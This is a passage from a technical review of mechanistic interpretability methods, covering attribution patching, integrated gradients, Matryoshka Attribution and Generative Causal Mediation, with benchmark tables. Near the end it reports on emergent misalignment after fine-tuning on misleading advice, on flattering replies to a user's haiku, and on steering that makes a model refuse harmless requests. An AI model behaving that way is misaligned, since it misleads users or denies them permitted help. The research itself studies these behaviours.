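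Zhang and Wang tested this warning on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of them and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Of the flagged components, 36% had estimates that far off. These figures imply that about 16% of all the components did, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely as average to have a bad estimate. The score was much more accurate outside the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects, and components with tiny effects matter least anyway.

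Zhang and Wang's main argument is that most of the error arises further downstream, as the later layers respond to the patch, whereas repairs such as the one for attention weights deal with a nonlinearity right next to the patched component. As evidence, they compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final score. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

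This comparison is not entirely fair to local repairs. Let z be the input to a neuron, f its activation function and g the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the second derivative of g(f(z)) is

g″ · f′² + g′ · f″

In the score, the local curvature f″ is multiplied by g′, the score's sensitivity to the neuron's output, but the test left out g′. The paper's measurements also suggest that the activation function matters a great deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to a neuron's input but only 4.3% for patches to its output. Both patches send the same value to the rest of the network, so their exact effects are the same and the difference in error comes from the activation function.

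For neurons, much of the error is local, and a researcher can avoid it with no drawback by working with outputs, as Kramár and colleagues did. The argument that the error arises downstream is more convincing for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patched these after the attention weights had been applied, so only later parts of the network could make the score respond nonlinearly.

### Adding the second-order term

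The proposed correction adds the missing term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Building H would be impractical, since an activation with 4,000 entries has 16 million second derivatives. The researcher can instead compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. Another dot product with δ gives the required value, δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, the whole procedure took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the plain estimate.

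Those timings come from correcting all components together. For component i, the joint product also contains a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other component j, so it includes interactions that patching component i alone would not produce. Removing them requires a separate product for each component, and each product takes more compute than the single forward pass of an exact patch. The correction therefore saves compute only if the researcher corrects many components at once and accepts some interference between them.

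Large patches cause another problem, because the curvature at the starting point may say little about the rest of the path. In the sigmoid example the correction only moves the estimate from −0.003 to −0.013, when the true effect is −0.50. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the patch into K equal steps, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results:

Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²) ], where aₖ = a + kδ/K for k = 0, …, K − 1

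With five steps, the sigmoid estimate becomes −0.48. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, K, while the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The researchers tested both versions on GPT-2 and on Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters. The score was the log-probability of one correct next token. In the name task, a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", and the contrasting prompt swaps the names. In the factual task, the model completes a fact, and the contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

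| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The five-step correction nearly removes the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Results are worst on the factual task, where errors remain at 32% to 64% across the models even after five steps. Integrated gradients should reproduce the exact effect with enough steps, but it left almost the same error on Gemma-2-2B, so curvature may not be the only source of error there.

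The paper also reports reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads. It describes these as reductions in the top-five error, but they match the drop in median error over all heads, from 4–7% to about 1%. Most heads have small effects that the plain estimate already gets nearly right, but the errors are larger on the few heads that a researcher most wants to find.

The plain estimate was much too low for a head that detects repeated names, in the fifth layer of GPT-2. By exact patching, the head's effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest. The plain estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's R was 1.32, well above the warning threshold. The plain estimates still ranked the heads well overall. The 20 heads with the highest plain estimates included 19 of the true top 20, and the correction added the last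 one.

The estimate was even more accurate for SAE latents. Zhang and Wang split GPT-2's residual stream at two layers into latents and patched about 2,500 of them per layer. The estimated and exact effects had a correlation above 0.999, even before correction. A single latent is usually a small part of the activation, so patching it changes the activation only slightly, and a linear approximation works well for small changes.

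To save compute, a researcher can correct only the components with a high R. On the GPT-2 name task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 was less useful in three other models, where it selected 7% to 19% of components and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

### Using exact patches to correct the rest

Exact patches can also reveal errors in the estimates for unpatched components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, exactly patches a small sample of components spanning the full range of estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate and uses the rest of the patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

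With 256 exact patches per layer on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The correction saves time on some tasks but not others. On a name task, checking the largest estimates alone took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On a grammar task, 32 exact patches were enough to reach 1%, so plain checking was about three times as fast as Guided-AP. Both approaches were nearly perfect at finding the ten neurons with the largest effects.

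Averaging over more prompts may not remove the error, because a component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned each head's average error from some prompts and added it to that head's average estimate on others. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of them, probably because, when learning the errors, they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large.

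### A model where the estimate failed

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) provide a warning from robotics. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right", or deleting the text. For some layers in the part that generates movements, they then compared the estimated effect of patching the attention output with the exact effect. They measured both effects on the model's error in predicting a recorded movement.

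The estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with exact patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5 were usually too small, and for changes of direction they could have the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimated effect of such a change was slightly positive (0.0002 to 0.0013), while exact patching gave a strongly negative effect.

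These components were the attention outputs of whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues had suspected that the estimate would be worse for large components. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate worked for the same kind of components in GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, and the study does not isolate the cause. A robot's movement error is also very different from a preference margin, so the result is weak evidence of how often the estimate fails in language models. It does show that the estimate can work in one model and fail in another, even when the method and the task are the same.

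### When to patch exactly

Attribution patching is well suited to screening thousands or millions of small components, such as neuron outputs and SAE latents. The researcher then runs exact patching on the components with the largest estimates and discards those that have little effect. To check for components whose effects were underestimated, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

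When a model has few components, there is little reason to estimate their effects instead of measuring them exactly. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP outputs, so patching each one across the whole prompt takes only 64 forward passes. Exact patching is also safer for attention queries and keys, unless the researcher corrects the estimate for saturation.

Claims about the size or direction of an effect also need exact patching. A researcher should patch a head before saying that it accounts for half of the shift towards flattery, or that it pushes the output towards criticism. The gradient estimate for the GPT-2 head that detects repeated names was less than a quarter of its true effect, and some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign.

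Evidence on the gradient estimate's accuracy in language models comes almost entirely from scores at a single token. A margin between two long responses sums hundreds of such terms, each with its own curvature, so the errors could partly cancel or build up. On preference pairs, *reward-lens* (2026) found that exact patching ranked a reward model's components very differently than their direct contributions to the rating did, but it did not test the gradient estimate.

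Before using attribution patching on a new model or score, it is therefore worth patching a random sample of components exactly and comparing the results with the estimates. Checking only the top candidates would not be enough, because their errors may not be typical and the check would leave out components that the estimate missed. For π0.5, a few dozen components would probably have been enough to show that the estimates were useless.

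## Integrated gradients and learned rankings

Attribution patching misses most of an effect when the score is flat at the original activation. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over many points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, and researchers have since applied it to preference margins and to components inside the network. A newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, starts from similar gradients but trains a ranking of the components directly.

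### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from a baseline x′, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the actual input x. The score of entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so the score is still a gradient times a change, as in attribution patching.

Take the saturated sigmoid again, with an actual activation of 8 and a baseline of 0. The true difference in the score is 0.50, but the gradient at 8 gives an estimate of only 0.003. Now divide the line from 0 to 8 into five equal parts and take the slope in the middle of each:

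| Activation | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.2139 | 0.0763 | 0.0177 | 0.0037 | 0.0007 |

The average slope is 0.0624, and multiplying by 8 gives 0.50. Nearly all of it comes from the two points closest to 0, where the curve is steep. For a single variable, this estimate must come close to the total change if we use enough points, because integrating the slope gives that change.

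With only a few points, the estimate depends on where they are. A common version uses the far end of each part, here 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The slopes at those five points give an estimate of 0.30. Ten points chosen this way give 0.40, and fifty give 0.48.

When the input has many entries, their scores add up to M(x) − M(x′), a property called completeness. (The large errors that Nguyen measured on OLMoE were failures to reach this total.) Completeness applies to the sum, and it does not make each score equal to the effect of patching that entry alone. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce flattery, so that the score is

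M(a, b) = a + b − ab

with both activations at 1 in the original run and 0 in the contrasting run. Patching either head alone leaves the score at 1, so both have an indirect effect of zero. The gradient at the original point is also zero. Patching both heads lowers the score to 0. Along the line where both activations move together, the gradient for a is 1 − t, which averages to one half. Integrated gradients gives each head half the credit.

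In this case, integrated gradients finds two heads that exact patching would miss if it patched one head at a time. A gap between the two methods is therefore not necessarily a numerical error, since they can measure different things.

### Components and the connections between them

To score components inside the network, a researcher moves the prompt's embeddings in m steps from the contrasting prompt to the original one. At each step, a forward and a backward pass give the gradient at every component. The score for a component with output h on the original prompt and h′ on the contrasting one is

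(h − h′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₕM(xₖ), where xₖ = x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

This takes m backward passes, however many components there are. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula is not quite integrated gradients, because the component's output may not change in equal steps when the prompt does. An exact version, called conductance, multiplies each gradient by the change in the component's output over that step. The two performed almost identically in the paper's tests, so using the simpler formula seems harmless in practice.

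*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method scores an edge from one component to a later one by multiplying the change in the first component's output by the average gradient at the second component's input. Researchers call a set of edges or components chosen this way a circuit. On many tasks, EAP-IG found circuits that preserved the model's behavior better than those found with a single gradient, although exact patching sometimes found better circuits than either.

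Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used EAP-IG with five steps to score more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B as it added two numbers of one to eight digits each, covering all 64 combinations of lengths. The edge rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that used the fact that a + b = b + a would treat both orders alike. The evidence is correlational, but it shows that an edge ranking can depend heavily on which examples of a task the researcher includes.

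Sun's work is also one of the few attempts to use these methods on answers of several tokens. The score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the patch, summed over the tokens of the expected answer. Its gradient is zero at the original point but not elsewhere on the path. Like the preference margin, the score uses teacher forcing. Sun also describes a version that compares probabilities over whole responses, which would take much more computation because it requires averaging over text the model generates.

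Another family of methods keeps to a single backward pass but changes its rules. These methods come from layerwise relevance propagation, which passes credit backward through a network while keeping the total the same at every layer. Three variants for transformers differ mainly in how they handle attention:

- RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so no credit reaches the queries and keys. It also holds fixed the divisor in normalization layers and part of each activation function.
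- AttnLRP does pass credit to the queries and keys. Where the network multiplies two quantities, it divides the credit equally between them.
- GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), softens the attention softmax during the backward pass, so that saturated heads still have a useful gradient.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents RelP as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients. In the comparison below, AttnLRP and GIM were better substitutes than RelP.

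### GrAInS: from a preference margin to a steering vector

GrAInS, which Nguyen and colleagues released in July 2025, applies integrated gradients directly to the preference margin. It scores input tokens rather than model components and uses the scores to build a steering vector.

For each prompt, the method runs integrated gradients on the token embeddings, using five steps in the text experiments. It then adds up the scores for each embedding's thousands of entries to get one signed number per token. A positive number means the token favors the preferred response. In the haiku example, if the critical reply is preferred, "love" would probably have a negative score.

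The next step is to make two damaged copies of the prompt. One has its three most positive tokens replaced by the baseline, and the other has its three most negative tokens replaced. At every layer l, the researchers take the activation h at the last token and compute two differences:

δ⁺ = h(prompt) − h(prompt without the positive tokens)

δ⁻ = h(prompt) − h(prompt without the negative tokens)

Because these differences vary from prompt to prompt, the method collects them over 50 prompts and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This gives one direction of each kind, v⁺ and v⁻, and the steering vector for the layer is v = v⁺ − v⁻. While the model generates text, the method adds a multiple of each layer's v to that layer's activation at every position, then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

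A principal component has no natural sign, because the opposite vector describes the same line, so the subtraction makes sense only once the signs of v⁺ and v⁻ have a consistent meaning. Standard principal component analysis also removes the average first, so it finds how the differences vary between prompts, which may differ from the shift they have in common.

The main test used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Nguyen and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to see how much steering reduced general performance. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

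| Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 69.27 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 69.15 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 44.62 | 51.49 |
| In-context vectors | 39.67 | 69.18 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 40.67 | 67.69 |

GrAInS raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.22 points and lowered it on MMLU by only 0.12. Contrastive activation addition, which steers with the usual difference of averages, came within three points of GrAInS on TruthfulQA but lost 17.78 points on MMLU. In-context vectors also steer with activation differences but without attributing anything to tokens, and they lost just 0.09 points on MMLU. This suggests that selecting tokens may not be what preserves MMLU accuracy. Rescaling the activations may explain much of the effect.

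The evidence that attribution helps is stronger on TruthfulQA itself. The same procedure reached 38.47% with three tokens chosen at random, 41.68% with tokens chosen by a single gradient, and 47.37% with tokens chosen by integrated gradients. Random selection therefore produced about a third of the total gain, and averaging along the path added 5.69 points. In text the model wrote itself, the share of answers that resembled the correct reference more than the incorrect one also rose, from 38.19% to 47.91%, although contrastive activation addition reached 46.52%.

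Another experiment replaced the margin with the log-probability of a single response, the preferred one for positive examples and the dispreferred one for negative examples. It tested two vision-language models on SPA-VL, a set of preference pairs about images. On average, the models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 46.73% of pairs without steering, 52.26% with the single-response score and 53.63% with the margin. The single-response score thus achieved about 80% of the margin's improvement. These percentages count pairs with a positive margin, so they should favor a method that uses the margin.

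The paper's token-removal test has the same weakness to a greater degree. Removing the most negative tokens raised the preference margin, and removing the most positive ones lowered it. But GrAInS chose those tokens for their estimated contribution to that margin, so if the estimates are accurate, replacing the tokens with the baseline should have roughly this result whatever the tokens mean. The test is a reasonable check of the calculation, but it can't show that the tokens cause untruthful answers. The changes in the text the model generates are more relevant to that question, but they come from steering every layer at once, so they don't locate the behavior in any particular component.

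### Learning the order directly

The methods so far score each component separately and then sort them by score. But the ten highest-scoring components may not be the best set of ten. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce flattery, a small set should include only one of them, leaving room for a different component.

Researchers had already trained masks to find good sets of components. A mask is a list of numbers that set how much of each component to keep. Training usually combines a term for the behavior with a penalty for keeping too many components. The penalty needs careful tuning, and each size of set needs a separate training run. Arora and colleagues instead train one ranking that should work at every size. They call the method Matryoshka Attribution, after nested Russian dolls, because each set contains all the smaller ones.

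The model's weights stay frozen, and every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components, and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into a mask by adding the same constant c to all of them and applying the sigmoid, so that component i has weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). Choose c so that the weights add up to k.
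3. Run the original prompt. Mix each component's output with its stored output from the contrasting prompt, in proportions αᵢ and 1 − αᵢ.
4. Compute a loss that is low when the model still behaves as it does on the original prompt. In the main experiments, this is the negative of a logit difference between two answers.
5. Use the gradient of the loss to update the scores.

At the end, sorting the scores gives the ranking. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, and the order never changes. Because the mask is soft, every component keeps some weight and the gradient can reach all the scores. In evaluation, the researchers use a hard mask that keeps the top k components completely and patches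 the rest.

The first training step has a close connection to the gradient methods. Write gᵢ for the gradient at component i times the difference between its two outputs, which is the attribution patching estimate but computed in the partly patched run. The gradient of the loss with respect to the component's score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) · (gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is a weighted average of the estimates for all components. A score therefore rises when keeping the component lowers the loss by more than average. At the start all scores are equal, so every component has the same weight t = k/N, where N is the number of components. Drawing k at random amounts to picking a random point on the path between the contrasting run (t = 0) and the original run (t = 1). Averaged over budgets, the first update is proportional to integrated gradients, minus the mean over components, with a path weight of 6t(1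 − t). Points near the middle of the path count most, and the two ends hardly count.

This result holds for plain gradient descent. The researchers mostly used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε. If ε is tiny, the first update depends only on the sign of the gradient, which discards information about how much each component matters. This caused few problems with heads and whole MLPs, but for neurons and SAE latents they had to raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻².

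After the first step, the scores and masks differ. The method then computes each gradient with the apparently unimportant components mostly patched, so a component's score depends on which others remain. The final scores no longer satisfy completeness, so an impossibility theorem for complete, linear attribution methods does not apply.

### Scoring rankings on a common benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods of this kind. One part of it keeps only the top k components of a ranking and patches all the others with their values from the contrasting prompt. Let D(k) be the resulting logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the contrasting prompt's answer. With N components in total, faithfulness is

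faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(N) − D(0))

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit matches the fully patched model, and 1 means it matches the full model. If the logit difference is 3 in the full model and −1 with everything patched, a circuit with a difference of 2 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with a difference of 7 has a faithfulness of 2, which can happen when patching removes components that lower the logit difference.

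The benchmark computes two numbers from the curve of faithfulness against the proportion of the model kept. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is ideal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behavior. By that advice, CMD would be the natural choice for studying sycophancy. However, the GIM paper argues that CMD can give a worse score to a method that correctly finds components with strong negative effects. If the method ranks components by absolute size, it includes these early, which lowers faithfulness and increases the distance.

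The benchmark has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks include choosing the right name, simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution's edge rankings had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

That lead is real, but an average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the selected circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, which the training loss rewards. Arora and colleagues also trained rankings to match the full model by using CMD as the loss. On ten tasks, the average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.96. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally produces an answer might prefer these rankings despite their lower score.

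Even a random ranking also scores well above zero on CPR. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model, and the interval from 50% to 100% makes up half the area. Over that interval, a random ranking's faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1, because at 100% the circuit is the whole model. This interval alone adds about 0.25 to the score.

To address these two problems, Arora and colleagues added a measure called compactness. It replaces the logit difference with a share that cannot exceed 1, the share of prompts on which the original answer still scores higher than the contrasting one. It also measures size on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. A random ranking then scores only about 0.05. The table gives averages on the benchmark's validation set for ranking attention heads and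 whole MLPs.

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Increasing the number of steps from five to ten greatly improved integrated gradients, but using 30 steps gave no further improvement (CPR 1.29). AttnLRP and GIM nearly matched ten-step integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. Matryoshka Attribution had by far the highest CPR. Without learning, it scored only 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, so the gain comes from the later training steps.

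Its advantage in compactness is tiny, however. For edges, the kind of ranking that won the leaderboard, it is behind EAP-IG, with an average compactness of about 0.83 compared with 0.93. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised the 0.83 to about 0.92 and lowered CPR only slightly. EAP-IG therefore remains a strong choice for finding the smallest set of edges that preserves an answer.

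Attribution patching did surprisingly badly in this comparison. On the name task, it scored 0.25 in three of the four models, no better than a random order. Zhang and Wang had found that it ranked GPT-2's heads well on a similar task. The likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark includes MLPs. The weak gradient methods and Matryoshka Attribution gave largely similar rankings for attention heads but not for MLP blocks, which are large components. One badly ranked MLP can spoil a circuit because the benchmark patches everything outside the circuit at once.

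For the same reason, exact patching of one component at a time was not the best method either. It averaged a CPR of about 1.1 on the public test set, although it needed at least 63,000 forward passes per task, while Matryoshka Attribution trained on 500 examples. The two methods disagreed about the sixth head in layer 9 of GPT-2, which earlier researchers had included in the circuit for the name task. Matryoshka Attribution and AttnLRP ranked this head highly, while integrated gradients and exact patching ranked it among the lowest. Other heads may compensate when only this one is missing, as in the example with two interchangeable heads.

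None of these models has a circuit known by construction, so the benchmark shows only how well a ranking preserves one chosen score. In the activation experiments, that score always involved a single next token. A preference margin could replace the logit difference in the training loss without other changes. But like the logit difference, the margin has no upper limit, and as in DPO, training might raise it solely by making the dispreferred response less likely.

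### Weights and judged behavior

The same procedure can rank changes to a model's weights. Instead of two prompts, the researcher compares two versions of a model, such as one before fine-tuning (w) and one after (w′). The mask now determines how much of each change to apply:

w* = w + α(w′ − w)

Each score covers one row of a weight matrix or a similar group of weights. Ranking the scores shows which parts of the fine-tuning matter most for a chosen loss.

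Arora and colleagues also used a version with reinforcement learning instead of fixed responses. The partly updated model writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge, usually another model, rates them. The loss favors responses rated above the group's average and penalizes the others. The gradient changes only the ranking scores, not the weights. The researchers used this version to study which weight changes are involved in refusals.

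This could be useful for tone. A judge could rate how flattering each reply to the haiku is. The ranking would then reflect text the model writes, whereas a preference margin depends on two replies chosen in advance. The judge's mistakes would also affect the ranking. If the judge rated every polite reply as flattering, the top-ranked weights could be the ones for politeness.

The experiments on emergent misalignment show what can be learned from ranking weights, although they use the ordinary fine-tuning loss and no judge. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to give misleading medical advice may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models on misleading medical and financial advice and on several harmless habits that also spread, such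 as British spelling or talking like a pirate. They then ranked the weight changes by how much each helped on the fine-tuning data and applied only the top-ranked ones.

The top 0.1% of the changes recovered nearly all the improvement in loss on held-out examples of the same kind. Less than 1% was enough to restore the trained behavior. Reproducing its spread to other prompts usually took more of the changes, and on some datasets a very small selection kept the behavior while almost eliminating the spread.

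That separation did not hold for medical advice in Qwen 2.5 14B, where bad medical answers and bad answers to unrelated questions appeared together as the researchers applied more of the ranked weight changes. Even where the two did separate, the ranking does not identify weights for the wider misbehavior. The loss covered only the narrow training data, so the lower-ranked changes are the ones that helped least with that data. Finding the changes behind the wider misbehavior would require a loss that measures it, such as one based on a judge's ratings of answers to unrelated questions.

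## Finding attention heads from pairs of long responses

In February 2026, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), a method for finding the attention heads behind behavior that spans a whole response, such as flattery or verse. GCM patches one attention head at a time, measures the effect on the preference margin between two whole responses, and then steers the model through the heads with the largest effects.

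### Why one token is not enough

One haiku in the data mentions spring rain, a doctor and lilacs. When the user claimed to love it, the model's reply began with "The" and praised the imagery, tone and structure. After steering, the reply began with "While" and criticized the lack of a clear connection between the rain and the doctor. Those first tokens are a poor way to tell the replies apart, because praise or criticism could follow either word. Looking for words of praise doesn't work well either, because the steered reply still called one line "a lovely sentiment" before explaining how to improve it.

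Verse depends on line breaks and rhythm, and any word in a poem could also appear in prose. Many refusals do contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which earlier researchers used to detect them, but a model can apologize and then help anyway. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues counted fewer refusals when they used another model as a judge than when they searched for stock phrases.

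Another option is to make the behavior depend on one token. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used opinion questions with two answers, A and B, so that the sycophantic and non-sycophantic completions differed only in the final letter. At some layers, however, this measure of sycophancy mostly reflected the choice of letter. Other layers that scored well on it transferred poorly to open-ended text.

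### From paired prompts to a ranking

GCM needs pairs of prompts that lead the same model to give contrasting responses. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 50 pairs for each of three tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Behavior to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy reduction | "I love this haiku" | "I hate this haiku" | Criticism |
| Refusal induction | Instructions to plant a flower | Instructions to plant a bomb | Refusal |
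| Verse | "Respond in prose" | "Respond in verse" | Verse |

The prompts in a pair differ at a single token, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the model answer both prompts. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and generated responses of 128 tokens.
2. Treat the answer to the contrasting prompt as the preferred response and the answer to the original prompt as the dispreferred one.
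3. On the original prompt, patch in one head's output from the contrasting prompt and compute the margin between the two responses.
4. Repeat this for every head and every pair, and average each head's results.
5. Rank the heads and steer the top k%.

Both responses are on-policy, so the pair reflects what this model writes rather than what an annotator likes. Their similar length also avoids most problems with unequal token counts. "Preferred" is only a label here, and in the refusal task it means refusing harmless requests. For example, one steered model refused to write a speech promoting peace, saying it might glorify violence.

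For the haiku, a positive effect means the patch moves the model towards criticism. Suppose the margin without a patch is −5. If patching head A raises it to −1 and patching head B lowers it to −6, their effects are +4 and −1. GCM ranks heads by signed effect, so it would select A and leave out B. The printed formula omits the unpatched margin, so it gives −1 and −6, but the order is the same.

A faster variant of GCM uses attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient of the margin by the change in a head's output from the original prompt to the contrasting one. The paper prints this change in reverse, as original minus contrasting. For example, if a head's output is a single number that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the gradient is 2, the score should be +1, but the printed formula gives −1. Anyone who used the printed formula and took the highest scores would select the heads that push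 hardest towards flattery. The reversed order is probably a misprint, since the heads the researchers chose with this variant steered the model as well as those they chose by exact patching.

A third variant, called knockout, replaces the head's output with zeros and doesn't use the contrasting prompt. This could miss heads that matter for steering. Suppose a head is active only when a request is harmful. Its output on the prompt about planting a flower is already near zero, so knocking it out changes almost nothing, but patching in its output from the bomb prompt might still cause a refusal.

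All three variants add up log-probabilities over the whole response, including words that have little to do with the behavior. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead compares a steered run with an unsteered one and treats each position in the steered response as a separate example for attribution patching. The score at each position is the logit of the steered model's top next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token. When both models have the same top token, the score is zero, which removes many routine words. This approach explains how a steering vector changes the output, whereas GCM starts from a difference that the prompts produce without steering.

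### How the researchers measured success

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, all trained with DPO. They compared its three variants with heads chosen at random and heads chosen by linear probes. For every choice of heads they tried three ways of steering:

- Difference-in-means steering adds the head's average output on contrasting prompts minus its average output on original prompts.
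- Mean steering overwrites the head's output with its average on contrasting prompts.
- Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small edit to the head's output that makes the preferred response more likely.

They varied the share of heads from 1% to 100% and multiplied the steering vector by factors from 1 to 10, which gave 120 settings for each combination of model, task, steering method and way of choosing heads. That makes 16,200 settings and 810,000 responses in total.

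Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it received top scores for relevance, fluency and showing the behavior. One human annotator labeled about 200 examples for each type of judgment and agreed with the model 82% to 95% of the time, with the lowest agreement on sycophancy.

The sycophancy judgment is also a fairly loose test of honesty. The judge compares the steered and unsteered replies and rates whether the steered one offers more suggestions or points out more flaws, so a model that invented flaws could pass. The steered reply always comes first in the judge's prompt, so any tendency to favor the first reply would inflate the success rate.

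### Which heads steered best

The table shows success rates averaged over the 120 settings. The first row averages over all models, tasks and steering methods, and the other rows show four of the nine combinations of task and steering method for SOLAR.

| | Exact patching | Attribution patching | Probes | Random heads | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
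| SOLAR, sycophancy, difference-in-means | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR, verse, difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

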